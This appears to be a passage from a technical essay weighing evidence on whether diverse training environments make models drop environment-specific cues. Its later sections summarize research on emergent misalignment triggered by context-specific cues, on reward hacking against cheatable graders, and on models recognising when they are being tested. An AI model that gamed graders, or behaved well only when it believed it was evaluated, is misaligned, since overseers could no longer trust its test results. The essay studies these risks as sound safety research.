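Their first theorem assumes E environments, each with a rule that labels its examples without error. It also assumes that the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most α for any pair of environments. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of environments in which a learned rule differs noticeably from the true one is then at most

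1 − (α + ln 2)/ln(E − 1) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2E)),

provided that α is no greater than ln((E − 1)/2). A second theorem gives a similar bound for two-class problems with noisy labels. The bounds become smaller as the permitted shift grows, and Zheng and Teng conclude that more shift brings the learned rule closer to the invariant one. They note that the bounds take no account of the number of examples or the complexity of the model.

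As stated, the first theorem seems too strong to be true. Since α is only an upper limit, a thousand identical environments satisfy the assumption even when α is as large as permitted. The bound also applies to rules learned by any training method. With δ = 0.05, it would imply that even a rule that ignored the data was noticeably wrong in at most about 4% of those environments. So the claim has to rest on the other results.

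One of these is a proposition that the best pooled regression is an invariant predictor if the causal relation between inputs and target is linear, is the same in every environment and does not depend on other variables. The proposition can't apply to inputs that are effects of the target. The cue X₂ is such an input in the small model of Arjovsky and colleagues, and pooled regression gives it a weight of 15/16.

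Zheng and Teng's regression experiment does include a cue of this kind. The target Y equals a multiple of X₁ plus noise of variance 1, and the cue X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance c. They compared three environments, with c = 1, 2 and 3, against thirty, with c running from 1 to 30. The model trained on thirty environments came much closer to the true relation. For pooled data, the weight on the cue is

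1/(1 + average of c),

which is 0.33 for the three environments and 0.06 for the thirty. But thirty identical environments with c = 15.5 would also give 0.06. The cue lost its weight because it was noisier on average, and the shift between environments was not needed.

A larger shift between environments can even increase a model's reliance on a cue. In the example of Arjovsky and colleagues, changing the variances of the two environments from 10 and 20 to 10 and 1,000 raises the pooled weight on X₂ from 0.94 to 0.998. Zheng and Teng exclude this case by requiring the noise in Y to have the same variance in every environment.

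Their experiment on Colored MNIST has the same difficulty. They kept one training environment at a 90% colour match and lowered the match in the other, then tested ERM in the environment where it is 10%:

| Gap between the two training environments | Average colour match | ERM's accuracy where colour misleads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 85% | 28% |
| 20 points | 80% | 39% |
| 30 points | 75% | 41% |
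| 40 points | 70% | 49% |
| 55 points | 62.5% | 56% |

Accuracy rose as the gap widened, but the average match also fell. Under the average-usefulness rule, the lower average explains the improvement. Environments at 99% and 71% would have a gap of 28 points but the same 85% average as environments at 90% and 80%, so the best pooled classifier would still use colour. Separating the two explanations would require widening the gap while keeping the average fixed, which Zheng and Teng did not do. Salaudeen and Koyejo's result also fits the rule. Their mixture with an average match of 63% led to an accuracy of 52.6%, close to the 56% in the last row, although they used three training environments instead of two.

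The network still used colour when the gap was wide. When Zheng and Teng swapped the colours of the held-out images, accuracy rose from 49.5% to 76.7% for the network trained at 90% and 50%, and from 28.3% to 84.8% for the network trained at 90% and 80%. Lowering the average roughly halved the effect of colour on accuracy.

### Training on many kinds of cue

In the Colored MNIST experiments, the cue that conflicts with the label in training is also the one that misleads the model in the test. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, asked whether training on examples where some cues conflict with the label can also make a model rely less on other cues. They studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. A typical mistake is to say that a person walking with ski poles is skiing.

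Yang and colleagues' benchmark, SpuriVerse, contains 124 kinds of spurious correlation. They started from questions that GPT-4o got wrong. GPT-4o and then human annotators selected the errors that a misleading cue seemed to have caused. For each selected error, Yang and colleagues generated ten images with the cue and ten without it. They kept a kind of correlation only if at least one of three models was at least 30 points more accurate without the cue.

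They then fine-tuned two fairly small models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on about 70% of the kinds and tested them on original images of kinds left out of the fine-tuning:

| Fine-tuning data | Unseen kinds, Llama | Unseen kinds, Qwen | Ordinary questions, Llama | Ordinary questions, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 34.4% | 71.2% | 79.8% |
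| One original image per kind | 59.2% | 45.6% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
| Ten generated images per kind | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

This is the best evidence so far that variety can protect against cues that never conflicted with the answer during fine-tuning. The test covers only about 25 unseen kinds, but the gains are large, and fine-tuning on ordinary questions did not produce them. The lower bound treats every cue as a separate dimension, which rules out such transfer. A pretrained model might instead respond to many cues through one general tendency, such as giving the answer that usually goes with the most prominent object. Training on examples where ski poles suggest the wrong answer could then weaken the model's reliance on umbrellas as a sign of rain.

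The loss of 14 to 17 points on ordinary questions makes the result harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to pay more attention to the whole scene, and that their earlier accuracy on ordinary questions had depended partly on shortcuts. The models may instead have learned to avoid the obvious answer, which is usually wrong in the fine-tuning data because every generated image contains a misleading cue. Avoiding it would also work for unseen kinds of cue, but would fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Mixing in ordinary questions reduced both the gain and the loss, as we would expect under either explanation.

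It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the number of kinds. In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced more and more of the ordinary questions with new kinds of spurious correlation. Accuracy rose on unseen kinds and fell on ordinary questions, but the number of conflicting images grew along with the number of kinds. With the number of kinds unchanged, using ten generated images per kind instead of one original raised accuracy on unseen kinds by 21 points for Llama and 33 for Qwen. So the number of conflicting images probably matters too, although the generated images may also be easier to learn from than the originals.

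*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) argues that each added environment shrinks the set of features that count as invariant, so methods that enforce invariance may discard useful information that only some environments share. ERM does not require invariance, so it can keep a feature that helps in most environments, even if we want it removed.

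### What "diverse" has to mean

*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) states that a model is guaranteed to generalize if it is optimal on all the training environments and was trained on "sufficient and diverse domains". For the invariance argument, the main difficulty is what counts as "diverse". Ruthenis calls training sufficiently diverse when the rules of thumb it requires would not fit into the agent's memory. Data from a thousand countries, each with its own animals, weather and terrain, might well meet that definition and still give the model no reason to stop using grass to recognize cows, if the cows stand on grass in every country.

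Premise 2 of the argument requires every proxy to conflict with reward in at least one environment. This is a separate assumption, because complexity alone does not guarantee such conflicts. Some proxies, such as acquiring resources, may rarely conflict with reward.

Even one conflict for each cue may not be enough. If cows stand on grass without hedges in one country and beside hedges without grass in another, each cue fails somewhere, but a classifier that adds its scores for grass and hedges can still recognize cows in both. The conflicts must therefore also cover combinations of cues. They must also make up enough of the training data to lower the cue's average usefulness, so an agent that rarely encounters a level where its proxy fails could keep relying on that proxy. Designers can create such conflicts for the proxies they have thought of, but for the rest they would have to rely on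 luck or on the kind of transfer that Yang and colleagues found.

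## What if the model can tell which environment it is in?

Opposite correlations cancel in pooled training because the model has to use the same rule in every environment. A model that can identify the environment from its input may learn a different rule for each, and the opposite correlations then don't push it to drop the cue.

### A marker for each environment

One version of Colored MNIST has two equally large training environments, with colour matching the label 90% of the time in one and 10% in the other. The best classifier on the pooled data follows shape, which matches the label 75% of the time in both.

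If every image from the first environment has a white border and every image from the second has a black one, colour's log-odds is 2.20 under a white border and −2.20 under a black one. Either outweighs shape's 1.10. The best classifier therefore predicts the label that colour indicates when the border is white and the opposite label when it is black, and it scores 90% in both environments. Its average log-loss is 0.28, compared with 0.56 for shape alone, so training strongly favours this rule.

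The conditional colour rule can be more accurate than shape even when the marker is imperfect. If the border indicates the right environment with probability r, the rule is right with probability 0.1 + 0.8r, which exceeds shape's 75% accuracy once r is above about 81%.

Invariance-seeking methods might not reject the rule either. Colour combined with border matches the label 90% of the time in both environments, so the combination is an invariant feature, and a classifier that uses it can satisfy IRM's condition.

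But what does the classifier do with a grey border? No training image has one, so its answers to such images have no effect on the training loss. Three classifiers that are equally good in training can behave very differently:

| Use of colour under a grey border | Training accuracy | Accuracy if colour matches the label 90% of the time | Accuracy if it matches 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
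| Ignores it and follows shape | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| Same as under a white border | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Same as under a black border | 90% | 10% | 90% |

Which of these we get depends on the network and the training procedure. Suppose the network codes all three features as +1 or −1, with +1 for a white border, and computes the score

1.10 · shape + 2.20 · border · colour.

A grey that the network codes as 0 would make it follow shape, but any grey above 0.5 would make it follow colour.

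An invariant feature that is always right, as the pursuit of reward would be, would outperform a rule that is right 90% of the time. But a cue may be perfect within each environment. If colour matched the label in every white-bordered image and in no black-bordered one, a conditional rule that followed colour in the first case and reversed it in the second would have the same training error as a perfect shape rule, which is zero.

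An agent that can recognise which world it is in could similarly learn a different proxy for each world. Each proxy would fail in some other world, as premise 2 requires, but the agent would never use it there, so training would not correct it. Only a separate pressure towards a single goal, like the one Redwood Research suggests, would work against this set of proxies.

Real environments often have markers like the borders. Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, found that the source of a PACS image could be identified almost perfectly from that image alone, which is unsurprising because the sources are styles such as photographs and sketches. In their medical example, a classifier should treat images from different brands of MRI scanner slightly differently, and it might identify the brand from the edge of the image while diagnosing the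 patient from the centre.

If the image already reveals the environment, telling the classifier the brand adds nothing, because an ordinary classifier can infer it from the image. Müller and colleagues prove that additional images from the same environment can improve a prediction only if they reveal something about the environment that the image itself does not, and the environment carries information about the label beyond what is in the image. On PACS, environment information gave no benefit. This could mean that the relation between images and labels is the same in every style, or that the network had already identified the style. On Office-Home, a single image did not reveal the source, but even giving the classifier the correct source did not help, which suggests that few useful cues there predict different labels in different sources.

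### Inferring the environment from unlabelled images

A group of images can reveal the environment even when no single image does. In the two-environment example without borders, shape and colour indicate the same label in 70% of the images from one environment and 30% of those from the other. A model can count these agreements without knowing any labels. It would identify the environment correctly 84% of the time by going with the majority of five images, which is enough to make the conditional colour rule better than shape. With 25 images, it would be correct 98% of the time.

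In *Context is Environment*, Gupta and colleagues train a model to make this kind of inference. Their method, in-context risk minimization (ICRM), draws a sequence of images from a randomly chosen training environment. A transformer (the type of network behind language models) predicts each image's label from that image and the unlabelled images before it. At test time, images arrive one by one from an unfamiliar environment, and the model uses the earlier ones as context for the later ones.

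Gupta and colleagues prove that, without context, an ideal ICRM model makes the same predictions as the best pooled classifier. As the model receives more context from a training environment, its loss approaches that of a classifier that is given the environment, provided the context eventually reveals what matters about that environment. In the example, the model goes from following shape, with 75% accuracy, to using colour in the way that suits the environment, with 90% accuracy.

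The experiments used environments that were not in the training data. One version of ICRM, called ICRM-Mix, trained on contexts that mixed images from all the training environments:

| Dataset and environments | ERM | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 25 images | ICRM-Mix, 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, writers | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.2% | 81.1% |
| Rotated MNIST, angles | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.1% | 92.6% |
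| Camelyon17, hospitals | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet-C, image corruptions | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 39.3% |

On FEMNIST and Rotated MNIST, the gain appeared only with context and was much smaller or absent with ICRM-Mix, which is consistent with the model inferring the writer or the angle. On the other two datasets, ICRM far outperformed ERM even without context, so inferring the test environment cannot explain most of the gain. Gupta and colleagues attribute the gain on these datasets to better features learned during training. Poor tuning of ERM may also have contributed on Camelyon17, where *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) reports that all the methods it compared performed similarly when properly tuned.

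Context helps in a new environment only if that environment is similar enough to the training environments. Its unlabelled images may form two clear clusters, but the learner still has to work out which cluster is which class. Gupta and colleagues prove that, when each class follows a normal distribution, a learner can do this by comparing the new environment with the training environments. The match is correct as long as the new environment is closer to some training environment than to any training environment with its two classes swapped. A large enough reversal of the cues can break this condition.

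A milder change can also mislead the model. Suppose colour matches the label 60% of the time in a third environment. Shape and colour then agree in 55% of the images, which is slightly more typical of the training environment where colour is reliable. With enough images, a model that had learned only to choose between the two training environments would assign a high probability to the one where colour is reliable. It would then follow colour and score 60%, although following shape would have scored 75%.

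### The case for using cues conditionally

A classifier that ignores every environment-specific cue gives up useful information. In the two-environment example, it loses 15 points of accuracy. Similarly, a radiologist who knows how each scanner distorts its images should do better than one who relies only on features that look the same on every scanner. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* argues that models should keep such cues and learn how to use them in each new environment.

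Its method first learns an invariant predictor, then uses that predictor's guesses to find out how the cue behaves in the new environment. Suppose shape is right 75% of the time and colour matches the label with an unknown probability q. If shape's errors are independent of colour's, the two agree with probability

0.75q + 0.25(1 − q).

If the predictions from shape and colour agree on 30% of the unlabelled images, then q must be 10%, so the model should reverse the prediction from colour. Shape is often wrong, but its errors average out, and the colour rule learned from the shape predictions is more accurate than shape.

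*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* proves that this works with enough unlabelled data if the invariant feature is at least somewhat informative and, given the label, independent of the cue. On Colored MNIST, with the misleading environment used for testing, adapting raised the method's accuracy from 70.6% to 88.1%. ERM scored 27.9%, and a network trained on labelled images from the test environment scored 89.9%. On the sketches in PACS, adapting raised accuracy from 69.7% to 71.8%.

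This is a good argument for conditional use, but the method needs an invariant predictor with accurate confidence levels before it can adapt. The paper calls this requirement perhaps the method's greatest practical challenge. Plain ERM doesn't separate invariant features from cues, so it has no trusted predictions to check a cue against.

Another policy is to use cues in familiar environments and fall back on invariant features elsewhere. Müller and colleagues tried this on Colored MNIST by comparing a group of unlabelled images with groups from training. If the group looked familiar, they used the ERM classifier, and otherwise they used an invariant classifier that they assumed to be available:

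| Classifier | Familiar environments | Misleading new environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.6% | 10.2% |
| Invariant | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| Choice based on a group of images | 84.1% | 73.1% |
| Choice based on single images | 84.0% | 14.0% |

Choosing based on groups of images kept nearly all of the benefit of colour and avoided the failure. It corresponds to the classifier in the table of grey borders that ignores colour when the border is unfamiliar. But Müller and colleagues had to build this fallback themselves, because it doesn't change ordinary training error.

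### Language models and the context of their training

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports behaviour in language models that resembles the border example. The paper studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, also makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Mixing harmless examples into the training data had seemed to prevent this.

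One experiment fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that were for fish contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of general questions, but it gave some when the questions mentioned the sea. When asked how to make a quick buck, it gave a misaligned answer 0% of the time, compared with 4.3% when the question specified the maritime industry. The rate also rose from 0% to 8.7% when a remark about being bored on a road trip was changed to mention a fishing trip instead.

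The effect was larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the same general questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompt look more like the code examples. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, that instruction led to misaligned answers 22.3% of the time for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Without the instruction, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture.

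That last result is hard to explain if the model had to use one rule for everything, because the insecure code would have dominated the average. But the two kinds of data are easy to tell apart, so the ordinary conversations could correct the model's behaviour in that setting and leave much of its behaviour in code-like contexts unchanged.

The separation was incomplete. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations, the rate under the Python instruction fell to 0.41%. This was still about ten times the rate without the instruction, but the later training had nearly removed the behaviour even though it did not target code-like prompts.

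A model can respond unpredictably to a marker that was not in its training data. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, and put the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" before every example. The resulting models claimed to be Hitler almost every time they saw that instruction. When the instruction was instead "When roleplaying, be funny!", which was not in the training data, some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time, although their training runs differed only in the random seed. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could also make the models adopt the persona.

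These experiments used small-scale supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers. The researchers also knew which contexts to try because they had made the data. Two changes that bring the training closer to reinforcement learning weakened the effect. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, training GPT-4.1 on its own answers instead of another model's reduced misalignment under the training instruction from 21.6% to 11.6%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% when the training data included written reasoning and 18.4% when the answers were generated without reasoning.

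Evidence from reinforcement learning is less clear. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained open models on programming problems with graders that the models could cheat. One version of Olmo-7B, first trained on synthetic documents describing the cheats, later misbehaved in 65% of cases on a test called Frame Colleague but in only 2.5% to 5.5% on three others. This pattern could mean that the behaviour depends on context. But the tests also involve different tasks, and the paper did not use matched pairs of questions like those about the road trip and the fishing trip.

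*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned cheating strategies for particular contexts and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments. Little else carried over, apart from a tendency to seek success or reward when it was fairly easy to get. The invariance argument partly predicts this result, since seeking reward was common to the training environments. However, the strategies depended on context.

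### Recognising a test

Safety tests and ordinary use are two important environments for a language model. If the model can distinguish them, its good behaviour in tests may not carry over to ordinary use, just as good accuracy on images with a white border may not carry over to images without one.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model whether a transcript came from a test. For each model, they chose up to five phrasings of the question that worked well on a separate sample. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real-use transcript, with ties counting half. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest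 model in each of the three closed-source families did best in its family.

Some of this ability may come from irrelevant details. Every judge rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, and the writer's identity explained about 11% of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues partly correct for this. They also stress that they measured whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it would consider the question on its own or act on the answer.

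Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, instead studied the activations of six open-weight models. In each model, they found a direction that separated "You are talking to a real user" from "You are talking to an AI evaluator", then used it to distinguish real conversations from prompts in an honesty test. The AUROC was above 0.7 at each model's best layer. However, real conversations and test prompts also differ in topic and style, so the direction may partly reflect those differences.

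A judge model found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would show it. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations towards the "evaluator" side, the models mentioned being tested more often. This shows that the activations affect what the models write about tests, but not that the models pursued a different goal.

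Models are likely to get better at recognizing their environment as they grow. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models are better at detecting when they are being tested, with the improvement following a power law. This is awkward for the invariance argument, which is mainly about very capable agents, because more capable agents can probably tell more of their training environments apart.

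To test whether a model acts on recognising a test, researchers need to change what it believes about being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers altered activations related to test awareness and safety-relevant behaviour shifted. Such a shift would not show that the model has one goal for tests and another for ordinary use, because a model that pursued reward everywhere might also behave well when it expected to be graded and differently when it did not.

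## Does it matter whether environments are mixed or presented in turn?

Ruthenis treats an agent that jumps between many environments as equivalent to an agent in one very diverse environment. The results can differ, however, in a way that favours the invariance argument. *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance* (Xu, Gu and Fang, 2024) studies a simple model in which pooled training learns both the invariant signal and the environment-specific cue, while switching between the same environments with large steps learns only the invariant signal. This requires no penalty or information about which features are unreliable. It is the strongest theoretical support for the argument so far, but it depends on demanding conditions.

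### How switching can shrink a cue

The learner's task is matrix sensing, which means recovering a hidden d × d table of numbers from examples. Each example consists of a random table X and an answer y. Write ⟨X, A⟩ for the number we get by multiplying each entry of X by the matching entry of a table A and adding up the products. In environment e, the answer is

y = ⟨X, A*⟩ + ⟨X, A⁽ᵉ⁾⟩.

The invariant signal A* is the same in every environment, while the cue A⁽ᵉ⁾ varies. In the simplest case, A* = uuᵀ, which has strength 1, and A⁽ᵉ⁾ = sₑvvᵀ, where u and v are perpendicular directions and sₑ is the strength of the cue in environment e.

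The learner predicts ⟨X, UUᵀ⟩ and adjusts the matrix U by gradient descent from a tiny starting value. (A two-layer neural network whose hidden units square their inputs computes a function of the same form.) Let r be the size of the invariant signal in U and q the size of the cue. While both are small, one update with step size η on a large batch from environment e gives approximately

new r = (1 + η) · r,

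new q = (1 + η · sₑ) · q.

U appears twice in the prediction, so the gradient is proportional to U, and the update multiplies r and q instead of adding to them.

Suppose the step size is 0.05 and the cue has strength 8 in one environment and −6 in the other. The invariant signal grows by a factor of 1.05 at every step. Alternating between the environments multiplies the cue by 1.4 and then by 0.7, so the cue shrinks by 2% every two steps. Pooled training uses the cue's average strength, which is 1, so the cue grows by a factor of 1.05 per step, as fast as the invariant signal.

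With strengths of 3 and −1 the average is also 1, but switching no longer removes the cue. Starting both signals at 0.001, the invariant signal takes about 142 steps to reach 1. Ignoring saturation (the slowdown as a signal approaches its final size), the cue has by then reached the following sizes:

| Cue strengths | Training | Cue's growth factor over two steps | Cue after 142 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
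| 8 and −6 | pooled | 1.1025 | 1.0 |
| 8 and −6 | switched | 0.98 | 0.0002 |
| 3 and −1 | pooled | 1.1025 | 1.0 |
| 3 and −1 | switched | 1.0925 | 0.5 |

For strengths 1 + M and 1 − M, the growth factor over two switched steps is

(1 + η)² − η²M².

The first term is the growth under pooled training, and the second is the reduction from switching. The cue shrinks only if η is greater than 2/(M² − 1), which is about 0.042 when M = 7. With a step size of 0.01, even the cue that alternates between 8 and −6 would grow by 1.5% every two steps. Many tiny steps in alternating directions have almost the same effect as one step in the average direction, so the benefit of switching depends on large steps.

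The cue must also reverse in some environments. If its strength only varied between 0 and 2, no update would shrink it. If a cue helps in most environments, it must reverse much more strongly in the rest for training to remove it. Suppose it has strength 8 in nine environments and training visits all ten equally often. With a step size of 0.05, switched training shrinks the cue only if its strength in the tenth is between about −19 and −21. A stronger reversal flips the sign of q and makes the cue grow in size from one round to the next. Pooled training shrinks the cue only if its strength in the tenth is below −72. For a weaker cue, with strength 1 in nine environments, the strength in the tenth must be between about −7 and −33 for switched training and below −9 for pooled training. Switched training can therefore remove a cue that reverses too weakly for pooled training to remove it, but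 the range that works is narrow when the cue is strong.

None of this would happen in an ordinary linear model, where each update would move the weight on the cue 5% of the way towards the current strength. If the strength alternated between 8 and −6, the weight would swing between about 0.82 and 1.18, with an average of 1, which is what pooled training gives. Deep networks multiply weights across layers, so similar shrinkage could occur in them, but its size would depend on the network.

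### What the theorems require

Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability above 99%, switched training ends close to A*, with an error that shrinks as the batches grow. The environments come in random order, and the proof needs several conditions:

- No cue's strength ever exceeds M₁ in size, and each cue's variance, divided by 1 plus the size of its mean, is greater than M₂.
- The step size lies between 24/M₂ and 1/(64M₁).
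- The cues are nearly perpendicular to the invariant signal, and both occupy only a few of the d dimensions.
- Each batch contains enough examples from its environment to measure the signals accurately.
- Training starts from very small weights and stops after a number of steps proportional to ln(1/α)/η, where α is the starting size.

A companion theorem covers pooled training when the average cue strength is 1 and the cue is exactly perpendicular to the invariant signal. In that case, training approaches A* plus the average cue without ever coming close to A*, so stopping earlier would not help.

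The range of step sizes is empty unless M₂ is greater than 1,536 times M₁. A cue whose strength never exceeds M₁ has a variance of at most M₁², so M₁ must be greater than 1,536. The theorem therefore applies only to cues that can be over 1,500 times as strong as the invariant signal, and only to step sizes below about 0.00001. It does not cover the example with strengths 8 and −6, where the step size would have to be both above 0.98 and below 0.002.

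These constants are probably much looser than they need to be, because the simple arithmetic already gives shrinkage at 8 and −6. To control random orders, measurement noise and the interaction of many signals at once, the proof keeps the change in the cue below 1/64 at every step. The theorem therefore establishes the mechanism, but not how much variation a real system would need.

The requirement that the cues stay separate may matter more in practice. Under this requirement, environments can change how strong each cue is but can hardly mix the cues. Xu and colleagues report that switched training fails in some toy examples when the mixing is as large as the changes in strength. Photographs from one country might show grass with hedges, and those from another might show it with fences, which seems closer to mixing than to a change of strength.

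The version for two-layer networks also differs from ordinary training. It leaves out examples on which the network's output is too large, and it rescales the weights after each update. The rescaling uses the size of the true signal in the current environment. A trainer wouldn't know this size, but Xu and colleagues expect an estimate to work.

### What the simulations found

The main simulations used a 100 × 100 hidden matrix with one invariant direction and one cue. Each update used 8,000 examples from one environment, where the cue's strength was 1 + M or 1 − M with equal probability. With a step size of 0.05, the model learned both signals when M was small, but training eliminated the cue once M reached about 5.

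The growth formula gives a higher threshold, with the cue shrinking only when M is above about 6.4. The difference is probably due to when training stops. At M = 5, the cue grows by about 2% per step and the invariant signal by 5%, so the cue has reached only about 0.016 when the invariant signal reaches 1. The cue then looks discarded, but it is still growing and would catch up a few hundred steps later.

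When the environments come in random order, chance also affects how much the cue shrinks. At M = 7, it shrinks by about 1% per step on average, but over 142 steps, ordinary random variation can leave it 60 times larger or smaller than that average rate implies. Strict alternation would avoid these swings.

As expected from the arithmetic, both signals grew with small steps, and the cue disappeared at step sizes of 0.05 or more. Another simulation compared switched and pooled training, using three invariant directions, two cues and an average cue strength of 0.5. Pooled training learned both kinds of signal, even though its batches were twice as large.

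Pooled training with very small batches should begin to resemble switching, because a batch of one example always comes from a single environment. Xu and colleagues tried pooled batches of 80 examples with cue strengths of 4.5 and −3.5. Training ended far from both A* and the pooled solution, and they conclude that it is unstable in this regime.

However, this is a poor test of accidental switching. The average cue strength in a mixed batch of 80 typically differs from its mean by only about 0.45, compared with 4 when every batch comes from one environment. Also, 80 examples are few for a 30 × 30 matrix, so measurement noise probably caused most of the trouble. A switched run with equally small batches would be the natural comparison.

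### Averaging and agreement

More generally, pooled training depends on the arithmetic mean of a cue's growth factors, while switched training depends on their geometric mean, which a single very small factor can pull down. Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020) had already used this contrast to design a training method in *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*. They compare averaging gradients to a logical OR, because a pattern that helps in only some environments can survive the average. The result may be a "patchwork" of separate strategies, like the local habits that the invariance argument has to rule out. Training needs something closer to a logical AND to keep only the patterns that help in every environment.

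Their example is two second-hand books of chess puzzles. A previous owner marked the solutions with red arrows in one and wrote them out by hand in the other. A reader could solve every puzzle in both books by following arrows or reading handwriting, but only learning chess would help with a third book.

Their method, the AND-mask, computes the gradient separately in each environment and updates a weight only if enough of the gradients for that weight have the same sign. Suppose grass helps prediction in nine countries out of ten. Averaging the gradients strengthens the weight on grass, while requiring all ten signs to match blocks the update. If the signs were random, all ten would match only about once in 512 cases.

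Parascandolo and colleagues tested this on a synthetic task whose invariant feature, a pair of interleaved spirals, was hard to learn. Each environment also had its own easy shortcut, and when the environments were pooled, a simple rule combining the shortcuts could classify all the training data correctly. Networks with common forms of regularization failed on new environments, and so did IRM. Only the AND-mask reached perfect test accuracy. It worked most reliably with a penalty on large weights, because some neurons respond to the shortcuts before training starts and the mask does not weaken those responses.

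A second experiment, closer to the setting of agents, trained a network to imitate a strong player of CoinRun, a game with many generated levels. The training data were 1,000 situations from each of 64 levels. Each batch came from one level, and the mask kept only gradients whose direction stayed consistent over time. The best masked runs imitated the player more accurately on 2,000 test levels than the best ordinary runs. The ordinary runs apparently also drew each batch from one level. If so, presenting levels in turn did not by itself give the full benefit of masking.

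*SAND-mask* (2021) shows that the AND-mask's strict agreement rule can create "dead zones", where disagreement between environments blocks learning. Lowering the agreement threshold reduces the number of dead zones but lets the model learn more environment-specific cues. With ten environments, a rule that requires nine to agree would allow the update that strengthens the grass cue. Parascandolo and colleagues themselves say the AND-mask is unlikely to be practical for every application.

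Plain switched training has no such rule. It enforces a much weaker form of agreement, because one large gain can outweigh several small losses, as it does for the cue that alternates between 3 and −1.

### Sequential steps in deep networks

There is another reason why taking turns might favour shared features, and it does not require the cue to reverse. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients in two environments. After a step of size α in the first environment, training computes the second gradient at a slightly different point. Averaging over the two possible orders, the total change in the weights is approximately

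−α(g₁ + g₂) + (α²/2) · ∇(g₁ · g₂).

The first term is the pooled update. The second moves the weights towards places where g₁ and g₂ point in similar directions, so a step that helps in one environment also helps in the other. This term contains α², so it matters less as the steps get smaller, as in matrix sensing.

*Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (Shi, Seely and colleagues, 2021) builds a method called Fish on this effect. Fish copies the network, trains the copy for one step in each environment in random order, and then moves the original weights part of the way towards the copy's. Moving them all the way would be the same as ordinary training that takes one step in each environment in turn, with the order reshuffled each round.

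Fish adapts Reptile, an earlier method for learning to learn, but Reptile takes its successive steps within one task. By the same calculation, Reptile favors agreement between batches from one environment. A cue specific to that environment easily produces such agreement, because it works for every batch there.

Shi and colleagues tested whether the grouping matters by running Fish with batches that mixed the environments at random, leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. This is the closest test of switching in deep networks among these studies. One of its tasks, CDSprites, requires a network to tell squares from ovals. Each environment gives squares one colour and ovals another, and no two environments share a colour. At test time, colour no longer indicates shape.

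| Dataset | Fish, one environment per batch | Fish, mixed batches | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDSprites, 10 environments | 100.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| FMoW | 34.3% | 33.4% | 31.7% |
| VLCS | 77.6% | 77.7% | 77.5% |
| PACS | 85.5% | 83.9% | 85.5% |
| Office-Home | 68.6% | 66.5% | 66.5% |

In the pooled CDSprites data, colour predicts shape perfectly, so ERM can classify every training example by memorizing the shape that goes with each of 20 colours. The colours also identify the environment, which would lead pooled training to keep them as a cue. Yet when each batch came from one environment, a model trained with Fish did not use colour at all. This is probably because learning which shape goes with purple doesn't help in any other environment, while learning to recognise an oval helps in all of them.

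ERM also learned shape, but it needed many more environments. Its accuracy stayed near chance with up to 20 environments and reached 95% only with 40 or more, presumably because memorizing the colours became harder than learning the shapes.

On photographs, the grouping made little difference. Fish beat its mixed version by about two points on PACS and Office-Home, and on PACS it only tied with ERM. Shi and colleagues also report that it is hard for Fish to beat ERM when there are very many environments, as in iWildCam, which has 324 camera locations. This fits poorly with the invariance argument, which implies that more environments should help.

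Even the proposed mechanism is uncertain outside simple tasks. Shi and colleagues found that gradients from different environments became better aligned during training with Fish than with ERM. But *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) found that on Colored MNIST and PACS, gradient directions under Fish fluctuated considerably and agreed less across environments than under ERM. Fish also brought no significant improvement. Switching may therefore make the network swing between environments without settling on what they share.

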